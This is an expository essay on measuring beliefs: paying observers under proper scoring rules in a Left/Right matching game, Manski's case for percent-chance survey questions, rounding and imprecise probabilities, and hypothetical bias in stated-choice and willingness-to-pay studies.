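# Paying observers for probability forecasts, and framing bias in hypothetical surveys

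## What it means to measure a forecast

Belief elicitation means asking people how likely they think an event is and recording the answer, usually as a number. Experimental economists use it to find out what players in a game expect of one another, and survey researchers use it to learn how many workers fear losing their jobs. Schotter and Trevino (2013), in *Belief Elicitation in the Lab*, find the laboratory attractive because it can turn expectations, which nobody can see, into data.

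Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wrote that how to check weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, largely because meteorologists could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was. The payment rule that economists now use most is based on the score he proposed. Schlag, Tremewan and van der Weele (2014), in *A Penny for Your Thoughts*, trace the older idea of paying people for their beliefs to the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who held in 1926 that the way to measure a person's probability is to offer bets at varying odds.

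A cheaper method is to describe a situation and ask people, without paying them, what they would do in it. Their answers can depend on the wording and on what the description leaves out. Paid forecasts of real events differ from this method in several ways at once, so if they seem to fix these problems, it is easy to credit the payment with an effect that comes from another part of the procedure.

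### One choice, four questions

Suppose two students at separate computers play a game for ten rounds. In every round, each student presses Left or Right without seeing the other's choice. One of them, the player, wins money when the two choices match, and her opponent wins when they differ. After five rounds, what do people expect the player to do in the sixth?

A researcher might ask, "How likely is it that she will choose Left?" and offer four answers: very likely, fairly likely, not too likely, or not at all likely. The General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, uses this scale to ask people about losing their jobs. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, objects that people interpret such phrases differently and that a choice among so few answers gives little information. Of two people who both tick "fairly likely", one may have 55 percent in mind and the other 80 percent.

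The researcher might instead ask people to imagine being the player and say what they would do. This is a *hypothetical question*, one about what would happen, or what one would do, in an imagined situation. The answer "Left" states what the respondent would choose and gives no probability. Even if 65 out of 100 people say Left, none of them necessarily thinks the real player has a 65 percent chance of pressing Left. To forecast the player's choice from these answers, the researcher has to assume that the respondents resemble her and would do as they say.

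*Hypothetical bias* is the systematic gap between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. If 65 in 100 people say they would press Left, but only 50 press it with money at stake, the bias is 15 percentage points. Most research on the subject concerns prices, and many of the published definitions collected in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021) refer to the gap between stated and real willingness to pay. Fitzgerald's *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) cites two pooled analyses of surveys on the value of things such as environmental services. One implies that people overstate what they would really pay by 35 percent, the other by 200 percent.

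The researcher can also ask directly for a number, such as the percent chance that the player will choose Left in round six. The answer is a *subjective probability*, the chance from 0 to 100 percent that a person gives to an event. Because it describes that person's own belief, one respondent can say 60 and another 40 without either misreporting. Asking this way assumes that beliefs are probabilities or, as Schlag and colleagues put it more cautiously, that people can usefully express them as probabilities. The report is unpaid if the respondent gets nothing for it, or gets a flat fee that does not depend on accuracy.

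The wording of a question can still influence a numerical forecast. A survey might ask half its respondents for the chance that the player will choose Left, and the other half for the chance that she will choose Right. There are only two buttons, so with large random groups the two averages should add up to about 100. If they are 60 and 50, the wording has changed the answers even though the event is the same, which is called a *framing effect*.

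The condition about the event is strict. If one version of the question mentions that the player lost the last round, a difference in the answers may simply reflect the extra information. Less obviously, a researcher also changes the question by switching from asking what share of players choose Left to asking for the chance that one randomly picked player does. Healy points out in *PJ's Elicitation Toolbox* that a belief about a share is a probability distribution over values from 0 to 100 percent, whereas a belief about one random person is a single number. The two are linked in theory, but he cites work by Leo and Stelnicki showing that people's beliefs do not follow the link. He recommends asking about one random person because it is simpler.

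In the last version, an *observer* watches the first five rounds on a screen, states the percent chance of Left in the sixth, and earns an amount that depends on which button the player then presses. The observer has no part in the event and no stake in it apart from this payment. The payment should follow a *proper scoring rule*, under which a person expects to earn most by stating the probability she really holds. Many natural-looking rules don't meet this condition. For example, if the observer earned one cent for every percentage point she had placed on the button the player pressed, she would do best to claim certainty for whichever button she thought even slightly more likely. The standard proper rules guarantee honesty only from someone who cares about the average payment and not about the risk.

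### Honest, calibrated and informed

Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, ran an experiment very close to the observer version, with buttons marked Green and Red. Their 48 Princeton students first played ten rounds of the game to become familiar with it. They then watched recorded play by seven pairs of New York University students from an earlier experiment by Nyarko and Schotter. After seeing a pair's first five rounds, each observer typed in the chances that one member of the pair would choose Green or Red in round six, learned what had happened, and repeated this for each round through round ten. Each observer forecast 35 choices in total and earned between $17 and $35.

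The observers were forecasting choices that had already been made, but this makes no difference to measurement. A forecast can be measured if the forecaster does not yet know the outcome and the researcher can check it.

One way to judge such forecasts is by their *calibration*, the agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Events that a well-calibrated person gives 70 percent happen about 70 percent of the time. Calibration cannot be judged from a single forecast. If an observer says 70 percent and the player presses the other button, the forecast may still have been good. Under one of the two proper rules in Palfrey and Wang's experiment, observers put the chance of Green between 71 and 80 percent on 38 occasions, and Green came up in 71 percent of them. On 39 other occasions they put it at or near 90 percent, the highest figure allowed, and Green came up in only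 51 percent of them. Several observers were forecasting the same choices, so these cases are not independent, but a gap of nearly 40 points between forecast and frequency is hard to explain by chance.

A forecaster can be well calibrated without knowing much. In a game where players press Left half the time, someone who always gives Left a 50% chance is perfectly calibrated but tells us nothing about any particular round. An honest forecast can also be inaccurate. In *Belief formation*, Hyndman, Özbay and colleagues (2012) paid outside observers to predict which of three actions a player would take. The payments followed a proper scoring rule, which gave the observers a reason to report what they believed, but nearly half of them would have earned more by giving the three actions equal chances in every period.

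A forecast can be a good measurement in two senses. The stated number can match what the person believes, and the belief can match the world. Dishonesty, carelessness and framing effects damage the first match, while ignorance damages the second. Researchers can check only the second against outcomes because, as Schlag and colleagues note, nobody knows the true belief that would serve as the benchmark for the first. A researcher therefore cannot tell from a badly calibrated forecast alone whether the observer misreported a sound belief or accurately reported a poor one.

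### Three design choices

The hypothetical question and the observer's paid forecast differ in whether the event is real, whether accuracy earns money, and whether the person answering takes part. (The form of the answer also differs, with a button for the hypothetical question and a percentage for the forecast.) A researcher can use the Left/Right game to change these one at a time.

| What the researcher asks | Event | Pay for the answer | Who reports |
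|---|---|---|---|
| An observer gives the chance of Left in round six and earns money by the result | Real | Yes | Outsider |
| The same observer gives the same chance for a flat fee | Real | No | Outsider |
| The player's opponent gives the same chance and earns money by the result | Real | Yes | Participant |
| An observer gives the chance of Left if the prizes were ten times larger, and earns money by comparison with other people's answers | Imagined | Yes | Outsider |
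| A respondent says what he would do in the player's place, for a flat fee | Imagined | No | Participant, in imagination |

Each of the middle three rows differs from the top row in one of the three choices. The bottom row differs in all three, so comparing it with the top row cannot show which choice caused a difference in the answers.

Studies in which the forecaster is the opponent are the easiest to find. Nyarko and Schotter's players forecast each other's moves during a game and earned money from both the game and the forecasts. Palfrey and Wang point out that this breaks what the statisticians Kadane and Winkler called the no-stakes condition, because the forecaster also gains or loses from the event itself. An experiment quoted in *Score Your Beliefs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, found that asking players for their beliefs and paying them under a scoring rule changed how they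 played, though only in early rounds and only for players with strongly asymmetric payoffs. Asking for unpaid statements about the opponent's next move had no such effect. Whether to pay forecasters and whether they take part in the game are therefore separate design choices, but their effects may interact, since payment that is harmless for an observer may change a participant's behaviour.

Paying for answers about an imagined event is harder, because there will be no outcome to check them against. In *Hypothetical Bias in the SG and TTO*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Granic (2026) used the Bayesian truth serum, which rewards people according to how their answers compare with those of other respondents. They tested it on two standard ways of valuing states of health, in which people choose between imagined risks of death or imagined lengths of life. Among 498 Dutch students and 1,298 members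 of the American public, the payment made no difference to the answers. Baillon and colleagues take this as support for the usual unpaid questions. The support is weaker than it looks, because nobody could observe what respondents would have chosen if the illness had been real, and the researchers say it is hard to explain to people why the scheme rewards the truth. Both the paid and the unpaid answers were about an imagined event, so the experiment isolates only the effect of the payment.

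A study can also fall between real and hypothetical. The researcher can describe twenty versions of the game, announce that the player will really play one of them, chosen at random, and pay the observer for her forecast of that one. Fitzgerald's definition of hypothetical bias allows for this because he treats stakes as real with some probability from zero to one.

Fitzgerald's use of the word "hypothetical" also shows how researchers come to treat these choices as one. He calls stakes hypothetical when a participant's choices have no real-world consequences. By that standard, an observer who forecasts a real player's behavior for a flat fee faces hypothetical stakes, even though the player and the button are real. Here, a hypothetical question is always one about an imagined situation, and a report with no reward for accuracy is called unpaid.

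A single study can include both paid forecasts and hypothetical choices. *Scaling Charitable Incentives* (2025) describes a survey in which respondents predicted the results of a field experiment and earned money if they came within 5 percent of the actual value. In each of twelve rounds, the same respondents also said which of three hypothetical physical activity programmes they would prefer their organisation to adopt. Comparing the two tasks does not test the effect of payment, because the predictions were about what a programme had achieved and the choices were about what respondents wanted. Even with payment, respondents overestimated the programme's effects.

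### Forecasts, intentions and things nobody will see

The kind of event being forecast also limits what a researcher can do. The probability an observer gives for round six is a forecast in the ordinary sense, because the player will press a button and the observer does not influence which one.

A prediction of one's own choice is different, because the person answering has some control over whether it comes true. A player who is paid to forecast her own next move accurately can announce that Left is certain and then press Left, whatever she would have done otherwise. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, study the general problem of which questions allow a payment scheme to make truthful answers worthwhile without changing the incentives in the original decision. Without payment the distortion goes away, but an unpaid question can still force an uncertain person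 to sound decided. Manski describes two voters in the 2000 American presidential race who both answered "Bush" when asked how they would vote if the election were held that day. When asked for percentages, one gave a 60 percent chance of voting for Bush and the other only 40 percent.

Some beliefs are about events that nobody will ever observe. If the player lost round five, nobody will see what she would have done in round six had she won, though people can have sensible views on this and state them as percentages. Such questions are often the important ones. Dominitz and Manski asked high school students in Madison, Wisconsin, what they would earn at 30 and at 40 with only a high school diploma, and what they would earn with a college degree. A student who goes on to college will never learn what she would have earned without it. Forecasts of distant events can eventually be checked, but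 that may not help a researcher who has to pay people this month. Schotter and Trevino write that survey researchers typically use no scoring rule partly because the outcome may not be known for years, "if at all".

Using a real event spares people from having to imagine one and gives the researcher an outcome to check forecasts against. Observers have no bet on the game to protect and no conduct of their own to make look good. Healy (2026), in *ExpEcon Methods*, summarises a classic review by Camerer and Hogarth, which found that higher pay reduced noise, increased effort, and made people less inclined to give answers that look generous or daring, but left the typical result unchanged. None of these effects concerns the wording of the question, so a well-paid observer of a real game might still say 60 when asked about Left and 50 when asked about Right.

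## Manski's case for asking people for probabilities

In *Measuring Expectations*, Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, recommends asking people for the percent chance of events that matter to them. For decades economists taught their students to believe what people do and not what they say. Manski argues that this rule leaves economists unable to explain choices made under uncertainty, because very different combinations of preferences and beliefs can lead to the same choice. His case does not rest on paying for accuracy, and nearly all the answers he reports come from surveys that offered no reward for it.

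### Why choices are not enough

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder part of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed; otherwise, both get nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimental economists have taken this as a sign that people care about fairness. Manski shows that a purely selfish proposer may make the same offer if she thinks the responder would refuse a smaller one.

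Suppose the sum is $100. A selfish proposer maximises the money she can expect to keep, which is her own share times the chance that the responder accepts. A fair-minded proposer, in Manski's example, cares equally about both payoffs and maximises the product of the two shares times the chance of acceptance. Either proposer may expect a lenient, demanding or greedy responder, which gives six combinations.

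| The responder she expects | Selfish proposer offers | Fair-minded proposer offers |
|---|---|---|
| Lenient: accepts $0 half the time, and always accepts $50 | $25 | $50 |
| Demanding: never accepts $0, but always accepts $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Greedy: never accepts $0, and is certain to accept only $100 | $50 | $67 |

The selfish column shows that the proposer's best offer depends on what she believes about the responder. A lenient responder accepts $25 75 percent of the time, so offering it earns her an expected $56.25, more than the $50 she would get for certain from an even split. A demanding responder accepts $25 only one time in three, so her expected take falls to $25. Each further dollar she offers him, up to $50, raises that figure by a dollar, so she offers half. With a greedy responder, the percent chance of acceptance equals the offer in dollars. Her best offer is again an even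 split, which earns her $25 on average.

Four of the six combinations lead to an even split, and two of those four proposers are selfish. If all six were equally common, an observer could learn nothing from an even offer about whether the proposer cared about fairness. Asking her for the chance of acceptance would often reveal her motive. For instance, if she expects a lenient responder, she is selfish if she offers $25 and fair-minded if she offers $50. But if she expects a demanding responder, she offers $50 whether she is selfish or fair-minded, so the observer still can't identify her motive.

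Economists who study why young people go to college face the same difficulty. They have usually assumed what students expect to earn, but their assumptions differ. Richard Freeman assumed in 1971 that male students expected to earn the average income of earlier students who had chosen the same subject. Robert Willis and Sherwin Rosen assumed in 1979 that young people took their own ability into account and knew how incomes were actually determined. Manski had shown in earlier work that if young people ignore ability when they forecast their earnings, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may wrongly conclude that they don't care whether schooling pays.

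Researchers usually get around the problem by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that people know the true probabilities given the information they have. They then need to infer only preferences from choices. Manski finds the assumption implausible for most real decisions, because people have to learn from limited data just as economists do. Labour economists still disagree about how much schooling adds to earnings, so he sees no reason to think that teenagers know, especially as nobody can observe what a graduate would have earned without college.

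Milton Friedman and Leonard Savage defended the assumption in 1948 by pointing to the expert pool player, who predicts where a ball will go without knowing any physics. Manski replies in a later review, *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations* (2017), that a pool player practises in a stable setting, while someone choosing an education cannot learn by repetition. To use the assumption, researchers must also guess what each person knows, since two people with different information can hold different beliefs that are both correct.

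### From words to percentages

All this gives economists a reason to want data on beliefs, but it does not show that survey answers can supply them. Other social scientists had long asked about expectations, mostly in words. Manski complains that people read phrases such as "fairly likely" differently and that a few answer options convey little. He also points out that one person may use the same phrase differently for different events. Sometimes the event itself is vague. For example, a long-running University of Michigan survey asks whether the country will have "good times financially" over the next year, and respondents have to decide what would count.

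Manski compared verbal and numerical answers in a small study of his own. In the weeks before the 2000 presidential election, an interviewer asked 50 people in Evanston, Illinois, to say in words how likely they were to vote, and also to give the percent chance. Of the 36 who said they would "definitely" vote, most gave 99 or 100 percent, but one gave 80 and another 85. Of the ten who said they would "probably" vote, one gave 40 percent and six gave 100. Manski concludes that the verbal question misses real differences in expectations. But the mismatch alone does not show which answer was better, since someone who said "probably" and then "100 percent" may have been careless with the number.

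The economist Thomas Juster had already compared the two forms of question against actual behaviour in 1966. He studied surveys that asked consumers whether they intended to buy a car or a household appliance within some number of months. He reasoned that a "yes" means only that the person thinks the purchase is more likely than not. Consumers with a 55 percent and a 95 percent chance of buying would both say yes, while one with a 45 percent chance would say no. Juster instead offered eleven answers that paired a phrase with a number, from "Certainly, Practically Certain (99 in 100)" down to "No Chance, Almost No Chance (1 in 100)". He found that the probabilities predicted individual purchases better than the yes-or-no intentions did. Some market researchers took up the idea, but economists largely ignored it for a quarter of a century. Manski extends the reasoning to imagined situations.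 Researchers usually tell people less about these than they would know in reality, and a percentage lets people express the resulting doubt.

Some psychologists objected that people think about uncertainty in words, so researchers should ask about it in words. Thomas Wallsten and colleagues found that most people prefer to express their own beliefs in words but to receive other people's as numbers. Nearly all were willing to give numbers if the situation called for it, and Manski argues that willingness and ability are what matter for a survey.

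Researchers can also catch contradictions when people answer in numbers. Someone who reports a higher chance of doing something within two days than within two weeks has made a mistake. *Eliciting Survival Expectations of the Elderly in Low-Income Countries* describes a test of this in India, where interviewers asked 447 older people to pick out beans to show their chances of going to the market within each period. Of these, 21 percent gave the shorter period the higher chance. A scale with three or four verbal answers would have hidden many of these errors.

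### The Survey of Economic Expectations

Manski and the economist Jeff Dominitz tested the percent-chance format in the Survey of Economic Expectations, a U.S. national telephone survey that ran from 1994 to 2002. Interviewers first explained the scale, saying, for example, that 2 or 5 percent might mean "almost no chance" and 45 or 55 percent "a pretty even chance". Respondents practiced by giving the chance of rain the next day.

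The main questions were about clearly defined events with deadlines. Workers gave "the percent chance that you will lose your job" in the next 12 months, then the chance that, if they did, they would find another with wages and benefits at least as good. Other questions covered having health insurance a year later and the chance that "someone will break into your home and steal something" during the year.

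Researchers can do arithmetic with such answers, which they can't do with verbal ones like "not too likely" or "somewhat easy". A worker who sees a 20 percent chance of losing her job, and a 60 percent chance of then finding one as good, has an 8 percent chance of losing her job and not finding one as good. Manski and a colleague made this calculation for 3,561 workers. Older workers thought themselves less likely to lose their jobs, but also less likely to find an equally good one afterwards. The two differences cancelled out, so this measure of insecurity did not vary with age.

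At least 95 percent of respondents typically answered questions about the probability of simple yes-or-no events, and they used the whole scale. Sceptics had told Manski when he began this work that people would refuse to answer or would say only 0, 50 or 100. Fewer people answered harder questions. About 80 percent answered a series on their income in the coming year, and 65 percent gave usable answers to one on their future Social Security benefits. In the income series, the interviewer pointed out when a respondent's percentages contradicted each other, so the final answers were consistent partly because of the interviewer.

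### Expectations against outcomes

Dominitz and Manski compared what 1,036 members of the labour force expected in 1994 with what a new sample of 1,024 reported in 1995.

| Event within a year | Men expected | Men reported | Women expected | Women reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No health insurance | 15% | 15% | 16% | 13% |
| Job loss | 15% | 18% | 21% | 18% |
| Burglary | 16% | 5% | 17% | 3% |

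Respondents' average expectations of health insurance and job loss came close to the reported rates, although nobody had paid them to be accurate. The job-loss comparison is loose because the 1995 question asked whether people had been out of work and looking for a job, which can also happen to someone who quit. Matching averages are also a weak test because they do not show whether people at greater risk gave higher probabilities.

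Following the same people over time is a better test. Michael Hurd and Kathleen McGarry did this with the Health and Retirement Study, a large survey of older Americans. Respondents who died between 1992 and 1994 had, on average, given themselves a 45 percent chance of living to 75, compared with 65 percent for those who survived, so the answers contained some information about individuals. Dominitz asked people to forecast their weekly earnings, re-interviewed them a year later, and found that the forecasts had been reasonable, though somewhat too optimistic and too confident.

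Men expected about three times as many burglaries as they reported, and women more than five times as many. Manski notes that other surveys had also found that Americans overestimate crime. Teenagers overestimated by far more when a national survey asked 15- and 16-year-olds for their chance of dying before age 20. The average answer was 20.3 percent, while the historical death rate was 0.4 percent. The median was 10 percent, so at least half the teenagers gave a figure 25 or more times too high, and a few extreme answers cannot explain the gap. Yet Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who analysed the survey, found the same teenagers' expectations largely sensible on a range of other important events.

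Manski concludes that people usually give sensible answers about well-defined events that are relevant to their own lives. Death and burglary meet both conditions, but both are rare and people put their chances much too high, so the conditions do not guarantee accuracy.

### What Manski says about incentives

Critics also objected that without a reward for honesty, people might not reveal what they expect. Manski grants that nobody can refute this outright, since researchers cannot observe what respondents think. But researchers can judge whether the answers are consistent and sensible, a standard he calls *face validity*, and he reports that answers mostly meet it. He adds that all survey research lacks such incentives, and that he knows of no evidence that this affects expectations questions more than other common survey questions.

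This claim only compares one type of survey question with another, so payment might still improve answers to both. Knowing of no evidence for a difference is also weaker than having looked for one and found none. In his 2017 review, Manski repeats that all surveys lack incentives but leaves out the remark about evidence. Face validity is also limited as a check, because someone who skews every answer in the same direction can still be consistent.

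Manski gave reasons why survey researchers did not use proper scoring rules. Researchers often cannot check whether the event happened, and they may doubt that respondents are indifferent to risk or can work out which answer pays best. These reasons explain why a household survey might not pay respondents for their forecasts. In a laboratory, the researcher can see which button a player pressed, so only the doubts about risk and understanding remain.

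### Fifty percent, rounding and ranges

A percentage can look more exact than the belief behind it. Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin suggested that some people who say 50 percent are using "fifty-fifty" loosely to mean they have no idea. Such answers can distort an average. If 80 people give an event a 5 percent chance and 20 say 50 because they don't know, the average is 14 percent, nearly three times what the people with an opinion believe.

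People also round their answers. In the Health and Retirement Study, most are multiples of ten and nearly all are multiples of five. In 2006, only about 12 percent of respondents ever gave any other number. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, in *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*, found that about half of respondents answered more finely near 0 and 100 than in the middle, while only about 5 percent did the reverse. This makes sense because the difference between 1 and 4 percent usually matters more than the difference between 51 and 54. The question format may also affect how often people answer 50. *Consumption and income expectations during Covid-19* reports no excess of 50s in a survey that asked for the probabilities of seven ranges of growth. In that format, 50 is a less natural way to say "I don't know".

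People may round their answers for convenience or because they have no exact probability in mind. Someone who says 30 percent might believe only that the chance lies between 20 and 40 percent, which researchers call an *imprecise probability*. Manski proposed in 2004 that surveys let people answer with a range. He and Francesca Molinari later tried this with 552 members of an American survey panel who had estimated their chance of living to 75. When asked what they had meant, 264 said their number was exact and 248 said they had a range in mind. The ranges were 17.6 percentage points wide on average.

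In a larger test, reported in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (2019), Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari analysed answers from 1,255 older Americans without dementia about their percent chance of developing it. Follow-up questions showed that 49 percent had a precise probability in mind and 47 percent had a range; the researchers could not classify the rest. The median range was 20 percentage points wide, and a tenth of the ranges covered 80 points or more. Vague answers are reasonable here because doctors have no tool for predicting a healthy person's risk of dementia, but the share with a range was almost as high, at 45 percent, in the earlier test about living to 75.

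The follow-up questions gave little support to the idea that people say 50 percent when they don't know. Of the people who first said 50 percent, 48 percent then gave a range, hardly more than in the whole sample. However, of everyone who gave a range, a sizeable share gave one that excluded their own first answer, which is hard to explain by rounding alone. People with precise probabilities also tended to give higher figures for very small chances in their first answer than after the follow-up. If the same happens with other rare events, it could explain part of the excess in the burglary answers, though hardly the answers of teenagers who put a 0.4 percent risk at 10 percent or more.

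Imprecise beliefs are also a problem for paid forecasts. If an observer believes only that the chance is between 30 and 50 percent, she has no single honest number for a proper scoring rule to elicit.

### Do people have an expectation to report?

A survey can measure even a vague belief. *Do People Have Economic Expectations?* (Andre, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) examines whether people have any expectation before a researcher asks for one. Right after respondents gave a forecast, the researchers asked whether they had held a "pretty precise" or a "rough" expectation before the survey, or had formed one only while taking it. Anyone who had held at least a rough one counts as having a prior expectation.

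Since people may misremember or want to seem informed, Andre and colleagues tested the question first. Among 304 American households, respondents reported a prior view 97 percent of the time on matters such as whether God exists, and 8 percent of the time on matters such as who would win the Malaysian Super League. In a second test, they had some people think and read about inflation, then surveyed them again a day later. This raised the share who reported a prior expectation by 22.5 percentage points, from 58.3 percent in the control group. The answers therefore reflect real differences, although the shares may still be too high if some people exaggerate how much they had thought about the economy.

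The main survey, in July 2025, covered 3,017 American households and asked each respondent about ten of 30 expectations. On average, 54 percent had a prior expectation. The share was 79 percent for retirement, 70 percent for household income and 65 percent for the respondent's own risk of unemployment. It was lower for inflation (60 percent), stock market returns (41 percent) and the Federal Reserve's interest rate (30 percent). This pattern broadly fits Manski's view that questions work best when they concern people's own lives, but personal relevance explains only part of it. Even when respondents said that a variable mattered a lot to them, 37 percent had no prior expectation about it. A third of recent stock traders had none about the stock market.

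People without a prior expectation were easier to influence. In an experiment with 2,953 British households, Andre and colleagues explained what a stock market return is, using an example of either 2 percent or 20 percent, and then asked for a forecast. The higher example raised forecasts by 4.9 percentage points among people who had formed their expectation on the spot, and by 2.6 points among those who already had one. People were not randomly assigned to these two groups, so the gap might have come from some other difference between them, such as numeracy. The researchers therefore ran a further experiment in which they compared each person's answers across several questions and told respondents that the example figure was random, and the gap remained.

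New information also had a larger effect on people without a prior expectation, but the effect faded faster. Half of 3,056 American households learned that professional forecasters expected inflation of 2.7 percent. This lowered their inflation expectations by 3.1 percentage points on average, and by 0.8 points more among people without a prior expectation than among those with one. Two to three days later, the effect had shrunk by 1.7 points among people without a prior expectation and by 0.8 points among the rest.

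Forecasts were also less closely related to decisions when people had just made them up. The British respondents said how they would divide an imaginary £10,000 between shares and a savings bond. For each extra percentage point of return they expected, people with a prior expectation put 1.38 percentage points more of the money into shares, while the others put in 0.75 points more. To test accuracy, Andre and colleagues compared 14 expectations with benchmarks such as professional forecasts and historical averages. People with a prior expectation were closer to the benchmark in eight cases but further from it in three, including the risks of a recession and a stock market crash.

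These results complicate one of Manski's replies to sceptics. In 2002 and 2003, the Michigan survey asked people for the chance that an investment in a stock fund would gain value over the next year, and asked many of them again six months later. If one person's first answer was 10 points higher than another's, their second answer tended to be about 4 points higher. Manski took this stability as a sign that the answers measured something real. They may have reflected real expectations, but a generally optimistic person could also make up a high number both times.

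Andre and colleagues mostly asked for quantities such as an inflation rate, so their experiments do not directly test the percent-chance format. Their findings are still relevant to paid observers, because the observers in Palfrey and Wang's experiment formed their expectations on the spot, as many survey respondents do. However, those observers had just watched five rounds of play, which gave them a basis for predicting which button a stranger would press in round six.

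## Why answers about hypothetical situations mislead

A survey respondent asked to imagine being the player has not watched any of the game, unlike Palfrey and Wang's observers. She does not know whether the opponent favours one button or how much she has won so far, so even a careful, honest answer is partly a guess. She also faces no penalty for saying Left if she would really have pressed Right. Better information would remove the need to guess, but she might still describe herself as bolder or more generous than she is.

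### What the scenario leaves out

Manski calls a hypothetical question an *incomplete scenario* if it gives people less information than they would have in the real situation. He set out the problem in 1999, and in *Measuring Expectations* he calls such scenarios the norm in research that asks people what they would choose. For example, a survey might ask a commuter whether she would take the train if the fare fell by a third, without saying how crowded the train would be or whether she would still have the same job. She would know both on the day itself. Her answer therefore reflects both what she wants and what she expects the missing facts to be, so two people with the same tastes may answer differently because they expect different levels of crowding.

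Longer descriptions help only up to a point. Weber (1999) observed in *Commentary on "Analysis of Choice Expectations in Incomplete Scenarios"* that real decisions have such a rich context that any scenario a researcher writes will leave something out.

Manski's 1999 analysis assumes that respondents realise their behaviour may depend on facts they don't yet have, and that they answer coherently and honestly given what they know. Few real respondents meet these assumptions, so the analysis sets an upper limit on what anyone can predict from answers about hypothetical situations.

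### The 30-to-80 percent bound

In February 2000, a Gallup poll asked Americans whether they would be more likely to vote for Al Gore or George W. Bush if the two were the candidates in November. An honest answer shows only whether a person's chance of voting for Gore is above or below 50 percent, so "Gore" could mean 51 percent or 100 percent. The yes-or-no questions about buying a car that Juster criticised have the same limitation.

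Suppose that Gore and Bush are the only candidates, everyone votes, and 60 percent of respondents say "Gore". Gore's expected share of the vote is lowest if all his supporters are wavering and all of Bush's are certain, and highest if the reverse is true.

- Lowest: 60% × 0.5 + 40% × 0 = 30%
- Highest: 60% × 1 + 40% × 0.5 = 80%

Gore leads the poll by 20 points, but his expected share could be anywhere from 30 to 80 percent. If *s* percent of respondents name a candidate, that candidate's expected share lies between *s*/2 and *s*/2 + 50. The range is always 50 points wide, and polling more people doesn't narrow it, because a larger sample only makes the estimate of *s* more precise.

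The bound applies to the expected share, and the actual share can fall outside it if many votes depend on the same piece of news. Imagine that everyone plans to vote for Gore unless a scandal breaks, and they all think the scandal has a 40 percent chance. All of them name Gore, so his expected share must be at least 50 percent, and it is 60. But if the scandal breaks, he gets no votes. Manski therefore notes that accurate predictions require people's choices to be largely independent. Their expectations about their own choices must also be right on average.

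Most polls probably do much better than the worst case. In Manski's small study in Evanston, 33 of the 50 respondents gave a 100 percent chance of voting for the candidate they had named, and only five gave 50 percent or less. His figures imply that the 35 people who named Gore gave him an average chance of at least 92 percent, while the worst case assumes 50. But the interviews took place in the last weeks of the campaign. More voters were presumably undecided in February, and a pollster who asks only for a name can't tell how many.

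### When "suppose" sounds like news

People can also infer more from a scenario than the researcher intended. When Dominitz and Manski asked high school students in Madison what they would earn with and without a college degree, they wanted to know how much each student believed the degree itself would add. The obvious wording, "suppose you choose to finish college", could have elicited a different belief, because a student may take it as information about herself.

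Suppose a student thinks there is an even chance that she is good at academic work. If she is, she expects to earn $80,000 with a degree and $60,000 without one. If she isn't, she expects to earn $50,000 with a degree and $40,000 without one. On average, she expects $65,000 with a degree and $50,000 without one, a difference of $15,000.

Now suppose she also expects to finish college only if she turns out to be good at academic work. When the researcher asks her to suppose she chooses to finish, she infers that she is good at it and answers $80,000. When the researcher asks her to suppose she chooses to stop after high school, she infers that she is not and answers $40,000. The researcher concludes that she expects a degree to add $40,000, nearly three times what she believes, although she answered both questions correctly as she understood them.

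Dominitz and Manski tried to prevent this by giving no reason why the student had or had not gone to college. Manski admits they are not certain the students understood the distinction. His polling questions carry a similar risk. They first ask for the chance that a person will vote. The next question begins "Suppose now that you will vote for President" and asks for the chance that she will vote for each candidate. Someone who probably won't vote might imagine that she went to the polls because she had come to like a candidate. This is the right belief to measure for an election forecast, because the pollster wants to know how people will vote if they turn out, but it would be the wrong one for predicting the effect of a law that made everyone vote.

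Observers of the Left/Right game could have the same problem. If a researcher asks an observer to suppose that the player presses Left in round six, and then to forecast round seven, the observer learns something about the player's habits. He would learn nothing about them if he supposed instead that the researcher had forced her to press Left.

### How far stated choices exceed real ones

Hypothetical bias can arise even when a scenario leaves nothing out. Researchers measure it by comparing what people say they would pay for something with what they, or similar people, pay when the offer is binding. Most of the pooled analyses below find that people overstate what they would pay, but the estimates of how much vary widely.

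In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods* (2019), Kanya, Sanghera and colleagues reviewed 50 papers with 159 comparisons of stated and actual willingness to pay, for goods ranging from mosquito nets to nature conservation. In the comparisons that reported average amounts, the stated amount was on average 3.2 times the actual one, with ratios from 0.7, an understatement, to 11.8. When they kept only the comparisons with enough statistical detail and gave more weight to the precise ones, the ratio fell to 1.79. In the comparisons that reported the percentage of people willing to pay, the odds of a yes were 2.37 times as high when the question was hypothetical. At that ratio, if half of people would actually pay, about 70 percent say they would.

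These figures may not measure hypothetical bias alone. Kanya and colleagues found that the hypothetical and real surveys often differed in other ways, and conclude that the evidence is more mixed than researchers have made it look.

The gap is smaller for ordinary shopping. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, pooled 77 studies and found that people overstated what they would pay by 21 percent on average. The bias was about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred valuations from people's choices among products with different features and prices than when they asked directly what people would pay, contrary to a common belief among marketing researchers that the indirect method is better. However, Penn and Hu (2018), in *Understanding Hypothetical Bias*, analysed 131 studies from a wider range of fields and list choice experiments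 among the methods that reduce the bias. The types of goods may explain the disagreement, since Schmidt and Bijmolt looked only at private goods.

Some studies find little or no hypothetical bias. *Valuing insurance against small probability risks* (2024), a pooled analysis of what people would pay for insurance, found no direct support for such a bias, although it cites an earlier study that did find some. *Combining stated and revealed preferences* (2025) cites two studies, by Mas and Pallais and by Wiswall and Zafar, in which hypothetical and real choices gave similar estimates of people's preferences. No single correction factor can therefore be right for every survey. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* points out that governments use such surveys to weigh the costs and benefits of large projects, where an uncorrected bias could decide whether a project goes ahead.

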